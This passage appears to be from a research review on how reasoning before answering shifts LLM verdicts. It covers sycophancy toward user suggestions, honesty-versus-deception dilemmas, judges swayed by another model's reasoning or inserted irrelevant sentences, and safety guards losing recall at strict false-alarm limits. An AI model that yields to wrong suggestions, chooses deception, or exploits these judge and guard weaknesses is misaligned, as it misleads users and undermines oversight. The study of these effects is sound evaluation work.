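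A user's suggestion is another kind of claim that a model can accept. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave six models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a remark that favored a wrong option. In five models, reasoning reduced the share of answers that switched to the suggested option. When a user made the suggestion and the original answer had been right, Qwen2.5-7B switched 38.3% of the time without reasoning and 8.2% with it. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 8.1% to 17.2%, and also raised it when the suggestion came from an expert or the original answer had been wrong.

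When a model's reasoning led it toward the suggested answer, the reasoning often contained a miscalculation, an invented fact or a contradiction. On questions without a right answer, such as everyday moral choices, the reasoning tended to leave out the drawbacks of the suggested option.

### Moral choices

Reasoning can also raise the yes-rate by reducing biases unrelated to the content of the items. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that, without reasoning, some Claude models leaned heavily toward no because they were biased toward that word and toward whichever answer the prompt listed last. With reasoning on, the apparent bias moved toward zero by 0.31 in Haiku 4.5, 0.28 in Opus 5 and 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, where the shift corresponds to a 35-percentage-point rise in the yes-rate. A researcher who compared only the yes-rates might call this rise an affirmative bias, although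 the answers had become more consistent.

Reasoning can reduce one part of a bias without reducing another. At the maximum setting, it nearly eliminated Sonnet 4.6's preference for the last printed answer, which went from −0.13 to −0.02, but left its preference for the word "no" in place. GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to favor the verdict yes, measured with letters, fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22 as reasoning effort increased. Its apparent bias in the ordinary yes-or-no test stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, so reasoning would have appeared to have no effect if that had been the only test. In GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning introduced a lean toward yes, and the apparent bias went from 0.01 to 0.19 and then 0.11.

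*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found a more uniform effect in dilemmas where being honest means losing something, such as a raise lost by admitting that a colleague did the work. The model chose between an honest and a deceptive option, labeled A and B in random order. When it had to choose at once, it preferred the honest option in about 80% of cases. Reasoning first made it more likely to choose honesty, and longer reasoning generally strengthened the effect. Because the letters had no fixed meaning, this was a shift toward honesty rather than toward yes.

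Yuan and colleagues then tested how far the reasoning explains the choice. They gave Gemini 3 Flash reasoning written by Gemma 3 27B, cut off before it revealed the decision, and asked Gemini to predict whether Gemma would be honest or deceptive. Half of the samples ended in an honest choice. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest choices and about 53% of the deceptive ones.

They compare the second figure to chance and call the reasoning an unreliable guide to the decision. But a rater guessing at random would also have been right on only about half of the honest cases. If Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the deceptive samples and 3% of the honest ones, its predictions of deception were correct about 95% of the time. The reasoning therefore contained much information about the choice, but nearly half of the deceptive choices followed text that seemed to lean toward honesty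 or leaned neither way.

The proposed explanation is that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of the model's internal states, so a model that moves through those states while it reasons will more often end up there. Consistent with this, deceptive choices flipped more easily than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled new reasoning or added random noise to the model's internal values. In one test, the researchers moved in small steps between the internal states behind two honest choices or two deceptive ones. With Gemma 3 12B, the original choice remained the more likely one along all 192 paths between honest choices, but along only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. Qwen3 4B showed no such difference until the researchers added noise.

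The flips may have a simpler explanation. The models were honest in most dilemmas, so the few in which they chose deception may have been close calls, which flip easily whatever the shape of the internal states. The results of the tests inside the model are harder to explain this way, but they varied between models.

### Judges that read another model's reasoning

The experiments so far change both what the model writes and what it reads before the verdict. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, changed only what it reads. One model answered questions and wrote out its reasoning. A judge then saw the answer either alone or with that reasoning, and had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. The judge wrote no reasoning of its own, so the experiment tests persuasion rather than reasoning-first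 judging.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Of these answers, 23.2% were correct. The pass rate is the share of answers the judge accepted. Precision and recall are calculated from the published error rates, with correct answers as the positive class. Each cell gives the figure without the reasoning, then the figure with it.

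| Judge | Pass rate | Precision | Recall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 33.9% → 25.2% | 84.5% → 95.7% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 46.8% → 46.6% | 88.8% → 82.8% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 38.0% → 49.2% | 91.4% → 75.0% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 48.8% → 69.1% | 90.5% → 56.0% | 1.87 → 1.59 |

Qwen3-8B accepted far more answers, most of them wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude and from 63.4% to 76.2% for DeepSeek. But d′, which measures how well a judge tells correct answers from wrong ones, fell for both, as it did for GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B. The accuracy gains therefore came from a stricter threshold, which helps when three quarters of the answers are wrong.

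Better-looking reasoning raised the pass rates of even the strict judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, 46.4% of the answers were correct. Seeing the reasoning raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 52.8% to 91.6% and Claude's from 48.8% to 69.8%. With the reasoning, Claude accepted fewer of the correct answers and more than five times as many wrong ones.

Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, including one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning and left the answer unchanged. The pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% when Qwen3-8B was the judge and from 48.6% to 18.4% when GPT-4o was. Putting the same sentences at the end lowered the pass rate less, to 86.0% and 39.2%. The judges were evidently responding both to how well the text read and to whether the answer was right.

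A model's own reasoning may similarly make it more likely to accept an answer. On another set of questions, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged each one immediately after producing it. As an outside judge, it accepted 61.7% when shown the reasoning and 53.7% when not. Even here, the reasoning was about the question, not about whether to accept the answer.

### Telling the explanations apart

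A request to reason can affect the verdict before the model has written any reasoning. Feng and colleagues compared the scores of the original and suggested answers at the first token of the reply. Qwen2.5-7B favored the suggested answer less when the prompt asked for reasoning than when it asked for a direct answer. Yuan and colleagues found that being asked to reason could be enough to make a model favor honesty. Part of the difference between label-only and reasoning-first answers therefore comes from the wording of the prompt, and an experiment that only switches between the two prompts can't measure how much.

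The judge experiment shows that text alone can move a verdict by 30 percentage points, but that text came from another model. To follow a model's own reasoning, Yuan and colleagues made the model choose an answer after every sentence, and Feng and colleagues measured which answer it favored at ten points in the reasoning. Both found that the favored answer can change during the reasoning. These methods show when the change happens but not which sentence, if any, caused it. When a model moved away from a user's suggestion, its text rarely contained an explicit correction.

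Comparing short reasoning with long reasoning can mislead. If models reflect longer when their reasoning contradicts their first guess, as Dang and colleagues found, long reasoning will come with more changed verdicts even if length has no effect. Yuan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by telling the models how many sentences to write, from 1 to 64.

Turning on a reasoning setting also doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Sonnet 4.6 at low effort produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of its replies, and Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1%. Comparing "off" with "low" for these models therefore mostly compares two label-only conditions.

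Reasoning did not always strengthen the answer a model already preferred. The honesty results fit this pattern, as does GPT-4o's drop from 36.5% to 29.1% yes on facts it didn't know. But Llama and Qwen, which leaned even more heavily toward no on such facts, moved slightly toward yes, and the Claude models lost much of their lean toward no in the moral dilemmas. Of the experiments here, only the moral-dilemma experiment and the one by Song and colleagues compare the words yes and no with other ways of giving the same verdict. The rest used letters, free text or words such as "truthful" and "certain", so they can show a change in what a model accepts, but not a preference for the word "yes".

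## What reasoning does to confidence and to recall at low false-alarm rates

Reasoning can change both a model's verdict and its confidence in that verdict. Confidence matters for a safety filter that is allowed to block at most one in a hundred harmless messages, because the filter has to flag only the messages the model is most confident are harmful.

### From an answer to a score

Chegini and colleagues, most of them at Apple, scored each item using the model's next-token probabilities. In the label-only condition, they ended the prompt with the opening of a formatted answer, so that the next token had to be the label. In the reasoning-first condition, they let the model finish its reasoning and then added the same opening. In both cases they read off the probabilities of the two labels and normalized them:

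score = P(Unsafe) / [P(Unsafe) + P(Safe)]

A threshold of 0.5 reproduces the model's ordinary answer, since it picks the more probable label.

To measure recall at a fixed false positive rate, a researcher raises the threshold until at most, say, 1% of the negative items score above it, then calculates the share of positive items that still score above it. In the invented example below, a model scores 200 safe and 10 unsafe texts, so a 1% limit allows two false alarms.

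| | Label-only | Reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the unsafe texts | 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.79, 0.70, 0.66, 0.55, 0.41, 0.30, 0.12 | 0.999, 0.997, 0.994, 0.993, 0.991, 0.990, 0.98, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Safe texts scoring above 0.5 | 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.58, 0.53, 0.51 | 0.998, 0.996, 0.995 |
| False positive rate at threshold 0.5 | 3% | 1.5% |
| Recall at threshold 0.5 | 70% | 80% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 60% | 20% |

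At the default threshold, reasoning is better on both counts. To allow only two false alarms, however, the threshold must be above the third-highest score given to a safe text. In the label-only condition, that score is 0.62, and six unsafe texts score higher. In the reasoning-first condition, it is 0.995, and only two unsafe texts score higher.

Fixing the false positive rate controls for differences in caution, because both conditions are allowed the same number of false alarms. Any difference in recall then comes from how well the scores rank the items. Precision also rises and falls with recall here. In the example, it is 75% for the label-only scores (6 of 8 flags) and 50% for the reasoning-first scores (2 of 4).

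### Higher accuracy, lower recall at 1%

Chegini and colleagues tested models on two tasks. In safety detection, the model judged whether a user's message or a model's response was unsafe, using nine test sets. In hallucination detection, it judged whether an answer contained anything the supplied documents did not support, using six test sets. Most of the models had no special training for either task. The exceptions were a version of Llama-3-8B that the team trained on about 128,000 safety examples with written reasoning, and the two Lynx models, which other researchers had trained to detect hallucinations.

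Each cell gives the figure without reasoning, then the figure with it. The averages weight each test set by its size.

| Model | Safety: accuracy | Safety: recall at 1% | Hallucination: accuracy | Hallucination: recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5% → 65.8% | 21.7% → 3.6% | 58.0% → 55.4% | 3.0% → 2.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% → 77.7% | 31.8% → 29.5% | 67.2% → 73.1% | 29.0% → 20.9% |
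| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% → 78.9% | 33.5% → 21.7% | 75.7% → 79.1% | 46.1% → 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% → 81.9% | 32.6% → 30.4% | 78.8% → 80.3% | 46.1% → 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% | 81.7% → 83.8% | 51.0% → 32.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% → 82.4% | 39.8% → 16.1% | 83.1% → 85.7% | 54.4% → 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% | 81.4% → 85.0% | 51.3% → 35.0% |
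| Llama-3-8B, trained for safety | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% | – | – |
| Lynx-8B | – | – | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% |
| Lynx-70B | – | – | 76.4% → 86.5% | 55.9% → 52.7% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of the 19 comparisons but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate in all 19. Nearly all of Lynx-70B's results on one test set are identical to Lynx-8B's, which looks like a copying error, so the Lynx-70B figures need some caution. For the model trained for safety, recall at that false positive rate fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. If one message in ten were unsafe, a filter with those rates would have a precision of about 82% without reasoning and 61% with it.

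The gap narrows as more false positives are allowed. With 15% allowed, reasoning gave higher recall in eight of the ten hallucination comparisons, but in none of the five safety comparisons reported at that limit.

Reasoning also affected how well the scores rank items overall, but differently in the two tasks. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Reasoning raised AUROC in seven of ten hallucination comparisons, so models generally got better at telling the two kinds of answer apart, except among the items they were surest about. In safety detection, reasoning lowered AUROC in seven of nine comparisons, even though accuracy usually rose.

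Reasoning can raise accuracy while worsening ranking if the default threshold was badly placed. On a set of messages from OpenAI's moderation research, reasoning lowered the safety-trained model's AUROC from 0.950 to 0.921 but raised its accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4%. A better threshold would have closed much of that accuracy gap without reasoning. The threshold may have been poor partly because the model learned from examples that contained reasoning and then had to answer without any.

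### Whether the models flagged more or less

Chegini and colleagues argue that models with reasoning reach high accuracy by flagging too much safe content. At the default threshold, their safety-trained model flagged 15.3% of safe texts when it reasoned, with a recall of 76.9%. The tables give these rates only for the reasoning condition, so we can't tell from them whether reasoning caused the false alarms.

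A diagram of how verdicts changed gives the missing counts for two models. The figures below come from those counts, with unsafe or unsupported text as the positive class.

| Model and task | Items flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, safety | 35.3% → 23.9% | 77.9% → 86.5% | 69.5% → 52.3% | 12.9% → 5.3% | 1.64 → 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, safety | 44.2% → 35.2% | 71.6% → 80.7% | 79.9% → 71.7% | 20.8% → 11.3% | 1.65 → 1.79 |
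| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 48.6% → 45.2% | 77.7% → 81.4% | 78.4% → 76.5% | 20.9% → 16.2% | 1.60 → 1.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, hallucination | 18.2% → 36.4% | 92.0% → 79.1% | 34.9% → 59.9% | 2.8% → 14.7% | 1.52 → 1.30 |

In three of the four cases, reasoning made the model flag less, with higher precision and lower recall. For Llama-3-8B on safety, discrimination (d′) barely changed, so nearly all of the shift was extra caution about calling a text unsafe. Qwen2.5-14B became more cautious and slightly better at discriminating. If the same safety verdicts had been answers to "Is this text safe?", Llama-3-8B would have said yes to 64.7% of the texts without reasoning and 76.1% with it. Because "no" would then be the answer that flags a text, reasoning would have produced more yes answers along with higher precision and lower recall.

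Llama-3-8B showed the opposite pattern in detecting hallucinations. Without reasoning, it flagged too few items and missed almost two thirds of the unsupported answers. With reasoning, it flagged twice as many items, and its accuracy rose although d′ fell.

Reasoning lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the safety task by about two percentage points, although Chegini and colleagues use the counts from this task to illustrate how reasoning improves accuracy. With reasoning, the model cleared 705 safe texts that it had wrongly flagged and wrongly flagged only 63 new ones. But it also cleared 998 unsafe texts that it had caught and caught only 45 that it had missed.

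### Why the errors become so confident

Without reasoning, the safety-trained model scored many texts between 0.3 and 0.7, and its errors were often in this range. With reasoning, it scored most texts below 0.1 or above 0.9, including texts it got wrong.

To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and read the score at that point. One harmless message asked for a script for a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools. Before any reasoning, Llama-3-8B gave it a 9% probability of being unsafe. The score fell to almost zero while the model described the request as a creative project that could be educational. It began to climb after the word "However" and had reached 99% by the time the reasoning mentioned people who may be vulnerable to scams and get-rich-quick schemes. Another harmless message, "Hey, I have a query", went from 0% to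 99% after the model wrote that the message could lead to a harmful request.

Among false positives, the scores also rose on average, in both tasks and with several models. But false positives by definition end up above 0.5, so selecting them almost guarantees an average rise. Averaging over missed unsafe texts would probably show a fall for the same reason. The curves are good evidence that models become confident in wrong flags during reasoning, but they don't show a general drift toward "unsafe".

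The counts for Llama-3-8B are evidence against such a drift. On the safety task, reasoning changed 108 verdicts from safe to unsafe and 1,703 from unsafe to safe. The model made 453 false alarms with reasoning, 390 of which it had also made without reasoning. Reasoning removed most of the original false alarms, but a strict threshold still has to exclude those that remain, and they can be as confident as the correct flags.

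The scores are extreme because each one is calculated after a single piece of reasoning, r. The score is P(Unsafe | x, r), not the average over all the reasoning the model might have written. If the reasoning concludes that the text is dangerous, the model will almost certainly label it "Unsafe", even if that conclusion was doubtful. The score then mostly measures whether the label agrees with the reasoning.

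*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. On one benchmark, models tended to be more confident in their chosen answer when their reasoning mentioned it more often, even when it was wrong. In another test, a model reasoned and answered the same question several times, with its earlier attempts still in its context. After one round, its confidence was close to 100%.

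As Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores. Stretching every score toward 0 or 1 without changing their order would therefore leave recall unchanged. Recall falls because wrong flags are now mixed in with right ones among the highest scores.

In a small test set, a few such errors can determine the result. Judging by the published rates, XSTest, a set of model responses, has 78 unsafe and 368 safe items, so a 1% limit allows three false alarms. At the default threshold, the safety-trained model with reasoning caught 97.4% of the unsafe responses. At the 1% limit, it caught none with reasoning and 78.2% without. QwQ-32B with reasoning caught 25.6% at the 1% limit but 92.3% at 3%, which allows 11 false alarms. These results depend on a handful of items, but the drop in the averages across thousands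 of texts is much harder to attribute to chance.

Chegini and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations for the gap in recall between answering with and without reasoning. The gap remained on all three test sets they tried, whether the labels were in capitals or lower case. One-sided reasoning could explain only a little of it. When they made Llama-3-8B list reasons for both verdicts before deciding, its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate on one safety set rose from 15.9% to about 21%, compared with 44.0% without reasoning.

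### Where reasoning helped

Some results differ greatly from the averages. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 research, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 26.6% without reasoning to 70.6% with it. K2-Think and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 improved by similar amounts, and Qwen2.5-14B and 32B improved by less. The smaller general models and both Lynx models did worse with reasoning on the same questions.

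Chegini and colleagues attribute QwQ's result to its low false positive rate on CovidQA, which was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so the threshold needed little tightening to meet the limit. This is plausible, but a fairly low rate isn't enough. On XSTest, QwQ's default false positive rate with reasoning was 5.2%, and its recall at a 1% rate still fell from 91.0% to 25.6%. Reasoning seems to help under a strict limit when it eliminates nearly all false alarms, leaving few confident errors ranked among the correct flags.

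### Evidence from other models

Several studies of other tasks have found that reasoning concentrates the scores. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), models rated emotions in videos on a five-point scale, and turning reasoning on pushed the probability of the chosen rating close to 1.0 in all three reasoning models. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that a judge's scores were more spread out without reasoning, and that removing reasoning often improved the judge's performance, especially when the researchers used the average of the distribution instead of the most likely score.

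The effect may depend on how developers train a model. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) benchmarked models on scientific questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had less polarized scores, while gpt-oss and Magistral, which also reason, had the usual extreme ones. It suggests that some models learn to weigh several options while they reason, which keeps their probabilities spread out. The benchmark compared finished models, so it can't confirm this explanation.

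Studies from 2026 have also found that reasoning models have low recall under strict limits on false positives, but these studies compare different models. Na trained a small label-only classifier called LeanGuard on the same examples as an existing reasoning guard (a model that screens messages for harm). At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. LeanGuard has a different architecture and reads the text in both directions, which could account for part of the gap.

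The same study also made a better-controlled comparison by training two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, one to reason before giving the label and one to give only the label. Their F1 scores were almost the same, at 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. This suggests that Chegini and colleagues' specially trained models were more accurate with reasoning partly because their training included reasoning, which put the label-only condition at a disadvantage. Na's comparison under the 1% limit did not include these two models.

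*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a follow-up on guards that also read images, found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared a specialized guard with a DeepSeek model at a looser limit of 5%. Their F1 scores on user requests were nearly equal, at 88.8% and 88.5%, but within the limit the specialized guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Models with similar F1 scores can therefore differ widely in recall at a low false-alarm rate, but this comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference. A direct replication would turn reasoning on and off in the same current model.

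### Getting usable scores from a model that reasons

One alternative is to have the model state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B on the safety sets. The table gives average recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

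Reasoning improved the stated confidence scores, but they remained worse than the label probabilities and gave zero recall on several test sets. This is probably because models choose from a few familiar numbers. If dozens of texts get a stated confidence of 95, a threshold must accept or reject them together. The new prompt also changed the label probabilities. With reasoning, they gave 16.8% recall here and 8.1% in the main experiment, so the amount of recall lost to reasoning depends on the prompt's wording.

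Running the model with and without reasoning and averaging the two scores works better. On the hallucination sets, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 51.8% without reasoning, 39.2% with it and 58.0% with the average. Averaging gave an accuracy of 86.0%, about the same as reasoning alone. On CovidQA, the average reached 79.2%, higher than either score alone.

The arithmetic suggests why averaging the two scores works. When the reasoning-first score is close to 0 or 1, it puts the average on the same side of 0.5, so the reasoning determines the verdict at the default threshold of 0.5. Within each group, the label-only score determines the order, and it still distinguishes doubtful cases from clear ones. The method needs a second pass through the model, but a label-only pass takes little compute compared with one that writes out reasoning.

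Averaging the two scores doesn't always match the better one, although Chegini and colleagues suggest it does. With Qwen2.5-32B on safety, the average gave 33.0% recall at the 1% false-alarm limit, compared with 36.1% for the label-only score.

One can also sample many pieces of reasoning for the same text and average the resulting scores to estimate the overall probability of the label. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) did this and found that some extreme scores moved toward the middle. The method can help only if different samples lead to different verdicts. In Na's image study, two samples from the reasoning guard disagreed on 2.5% of text items, so averaging would leave most of that guard's scores near zero or one.

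The easiest remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is, for example, at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, this raised recall at a 1% false positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B with reasoning, and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Because the false positive rate was fixed, the instruction must have improved how the scores ranked the messages, not just made the model more cautious. The label-only condition gained less from such instructions but still had higher recall overall.

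## Measured precision and recall on other classification tasks

A safety filter needs a very low false alarm rate, but in most classification work people simply take the model's ordinary answer. To see what reasoning does to that answer, a reader needs precision and recall for the same items with and without it. Few studies publish both. Many report only the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

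Swapping precision and recall leaves F1 unchanged, so F1 can stay the same even when a model answers yes much more or less often. Suppose 17% of a set of texts have some trait. A model with 80% precision and 55% recall has an F1 of 0.65, and so does a model with 55% precision and 80% recall. The first answers yes for 11.7% of the texts and the second for 24.7%.

The 17% comes from *Improving Alignment Between Human and Machine Codes* (Anglin, Milan and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered yes-or-no questions about psychological traits in writing. The traits were gratitude, positive meaning making (reporting something good that came out of a bad event) and negative core beliefs (sweeping negative judgments about oneself, other people or the world). For each trait, the researchers assembled 50 versions of the question, picked the best and the worst, then added a request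 to reason step by step before answering yes or no.

Anglin and colleagues found that asking for reasoning brought marginal gains at best, and only with the worst versions of the question. Examples that gave an explanation after each answer did no better. The wording of the question mattered far more. For meaning making, Llama's F1 was 0.33 with the worst version and 0.66 with the best. They report these comparisons as F1 scores, so a difference near zero could mean that reasoning changed nothing or that it raised precision and lowered recall. The comparison set for meaning making also contained only 46 texts with the trait, so each one changed recall by about two percentage points.

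Two other studies report enough detail to compare both precision and recall. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on four political science tasks, one of which was to decide whether the opening of a newspaper article gave a positive or negative impression of the US economy. *Beyond Prompting* (Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 whether Java code had security vulnerabilities. Each cell in the table gives the figure without a request to reason, then the figure with one.

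| Task | Model | Positive class | Answer that marks it | Precision | Recall | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic news | Gemma 3 | Positive tone | "Positive" | 63.8% → 63.6% | 63.0% → 59.3% | 38.1% → 36.0% |
| Economic news | Llama 3.1 | Positive tone | "Positive" | ≈62% → 63.2% | ≈69% → 74.1% | ≈43% → 45.2% |
| Economic news | GPT-OSS | Positive tone | "Positive" | 65.4% → 66.7% | 63.0% → 63.0% | 37.1% → 36.4% |
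| Economic news | Qwen 3 | Positive tone | "Positive" | 65.1% → 67.1% | 67.9% → 70.4% | 40.2% → 40.5% |
| Code, "Are there vulnerabilities?" | GPT-3.5 | Vulnerable | Yes | 51.6% → 50.4% | 82.5% → 76.5% | 80.7% → 76.9% |
| Code, "Are there no vulnerabilities?" | GPT-3.5 | Vulnerable | No | 51.9% → 51.8% | 81.5% → 87.2% | 20.9% → 15.5% |
| Code, "Are there vulnerabilities?" | Llama 2 | Vulnerable | Yes | 49.8% → 44.1% | 87.2% → 67.0% | 87.4% → 70.7% |
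| Code, "Are there no vulnerabilities?" | Llama 2 | Vulnerable | No | 50.6% → 52.1% | 88.4% → 59.8% | 12.0% → 43.8% |

For the economic news, the yes-rate is the share of "Positive" answers. The paper gives macro averages, so the table uses whole-number counts that reproduce its accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Llama's figures without the request are approximate because a few of its replies fit neither label. The code figures combine five wordings of each question and leave out replies with no clear verdict.

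### Political texts

Reasoning hardly changed the results for economic news. Of the 162 articles with a positive tone, Gemma 3 found six fewer when asked to reason, and Qwen 3 found four more. McLaren and colleagues ran each condition once, with settings that let a model's answers vary between runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

GPT-OSS, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 reason by default, so for them the comparison is between unprompted and requested reasoning. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 even wrote much less when the prompt asked for reasoning. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 give a better test, and recall rose for one and fell for the other.

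The effects look much larger in the published F1 scores. DeepSeek R1's F1 on the economic news fell from 0.713 to 0.474 when it was asked to reason. McLaren and colleagues suggest that the model may have second-guessed initially correct judgments. But its accuracy fell only from 72.9% to 71.9%.

These figures can't all describe a choice between two labels. With the request, DeepSeek's macro recall was 0.469, so its recalls for the two classes would add up to 0.938. Accuracy is the average of those recalls weighted by class size, and the larger class contains 61% of the articles, so accuracy would have to be below 60%.

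The scores are probably low because a few replies contained something other than the two labels, and the scoring treated this as a third class with a score of zero. Averaging over three classes instead of two lowers every measure by a third. Correcting for this gives an F1 of about 0.71, almost the same as without the request. About eight such replies among the 420 would be enough to produce the published figures.

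The same problem makes reasoning look helpful for Llama 3.1, whose F1 rose from 0.474 to 0.726 while its accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 73.3%. McLaren and colleagues conclude that chain of thought has erratic effects on annotation. On this task, at least, much of this comes from the effect of a few stray replies on the scores.

In another of their tasks, the models read sentences from European Parliament speeches and first decided, yes or no, whether each discussed the effects of climate change, pollution or environmental destruction. Only 10.8% did. For those sentences, the models also judged whether the effects had a specific setting and whether they were close to home. The published measures average over these questions and the classes within them, so the yes-rate can't be worked out from them. Stray replies may also have distorted the measures.

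On this task the six models moved in every possible direction:

- Macro precision and recall both rose for GPT-OSS, from 0.52 to 0.59 and from 0.60 to 0.65.
- Both fell for Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1.
- Precision rose and recall fell slightly for Llama 3.1 (0.54 to 0.59, and 0.81 to 0.80) and Qwen 2.5 (0.70 to 0.73, and 0.79 to 0.77).
- Precision fell and recall rose for Qwen 3, from 0.75 to 0.72 and from 0.72 to 0.76.

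Llama's accuracy also rose, from 78.7% to 86.3%. The right answer to the first question is no for nearly nine sentences in ten, so a gain that large probably means Llama gave fewer false yes answers. Gemma's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 78.6%, which suggests that it gave more of them. The rarity of the positive class therefore doesn't determine whether reasoning makes a model more cautious.

### Software vulnerabilities

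The vulnerability study used older models, but it is useful because it gives full counts and also asks the reverse question. Hinrichs and colleagues used 77 Java methods (short, named blocks of code) with a known vulnerability and 77 without one, which came from code in which programmers had fixed a flaw. They wrote ten wordings that asked whether vulnerabilities were present and ten that asked whether they were absent. The table uses only the half of the wordings that were yes-or-no questions. The rest were instructions such as "Check the code below for any vulnerabilities."

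The prompts that didn't ask for reasoning left the form of the reply open, and GPT-3.5 typically wrote more than a thousand characters, so these prompts were not truly label-only. A person then read the replies, using software to help with repeated ones, and recorded each verdict on the code as vulnerable, safe or unclear. The table therefore counts any reply that amounts to yes as a "yes", whatever its wording.

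For the reasoning condition, Hinrichs and colleagues used the two-call method of Kojima and colleagues, with a second prompt that asked the model to complete the sentence "Therefore, the number of vulnerabilities is". That wording might itself encourage the model to find at least one.

Neither model could tell vulnerable methods from safe ones. On the direct questions, GPT-3.5 flagged 82.5% of the vulnerable methods and 78.9% of the safe ones when it wasn't asked to reason, and 76.5% and 77.3% when it was. Precision stayed near 50%, the same as flagging methods at random.

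F1 does not reveal this failure, because a program that called every method vulnerable would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.67. Hinrichs and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.69 without the request to reason and 0.35 to 0.72 with it, so most of the scores are no better than that program's. Llama 2 produced both the 0.35, based on 50 usable verdicts out of 154, and the 0.72, based on 39.

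When Llama 2 reasoned, the share of its replies that gave no clear verdict on the five direct questions rose from 16% to 72%. Its 67.0% recall in the table covers only the replies with a verdict. Over all the vulnerable methods, its recall fell from 72.7% to 17.4%.

Hinrichs and colleagues reversed the question to test whether the models simply tend to answer yes. On average, GPT-3.5 did not, but it was biased toward calling code vulnerable. Without the request to reason, it called 80.7% of the methods vulnerable when asked whether they had vulnerabilities and 79.1% when asked whether they were free of them. Across both kinds of question, 50.8% of its verdicts amounted to a yes, almost exactly the 50% that a consistent model would give.

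The average hides large differences between wordings. GPT-3.5 called 94.5% of the methods vulnerable when asked "Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code?" and 59.9% when asked "Does the code below contain vulnerabilities?" Reasoning lowered the first figure to 81.2% and raised the second to 70.3%. A researcher who tried only the first question could have reported that reasoning makes the model less likely to call code vulnerable, and one who tried only the second could have reported the opposite.

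When asked to reason, GPT-3.5 flagged fewer methods on the direct questions but more on the reversed ones. Its recall on the reversed questions rose from 81.5% to 87.2% while precision stayed the same, so it also raised more false alarms. On both kinds of question, the share of verdicts that amounted to yes fell by about four or five percentage points. Reasoning may have made the model a little less willing to agree with what the question proposed, but the follow-up prompt about the number of vulnerabilities also changed.

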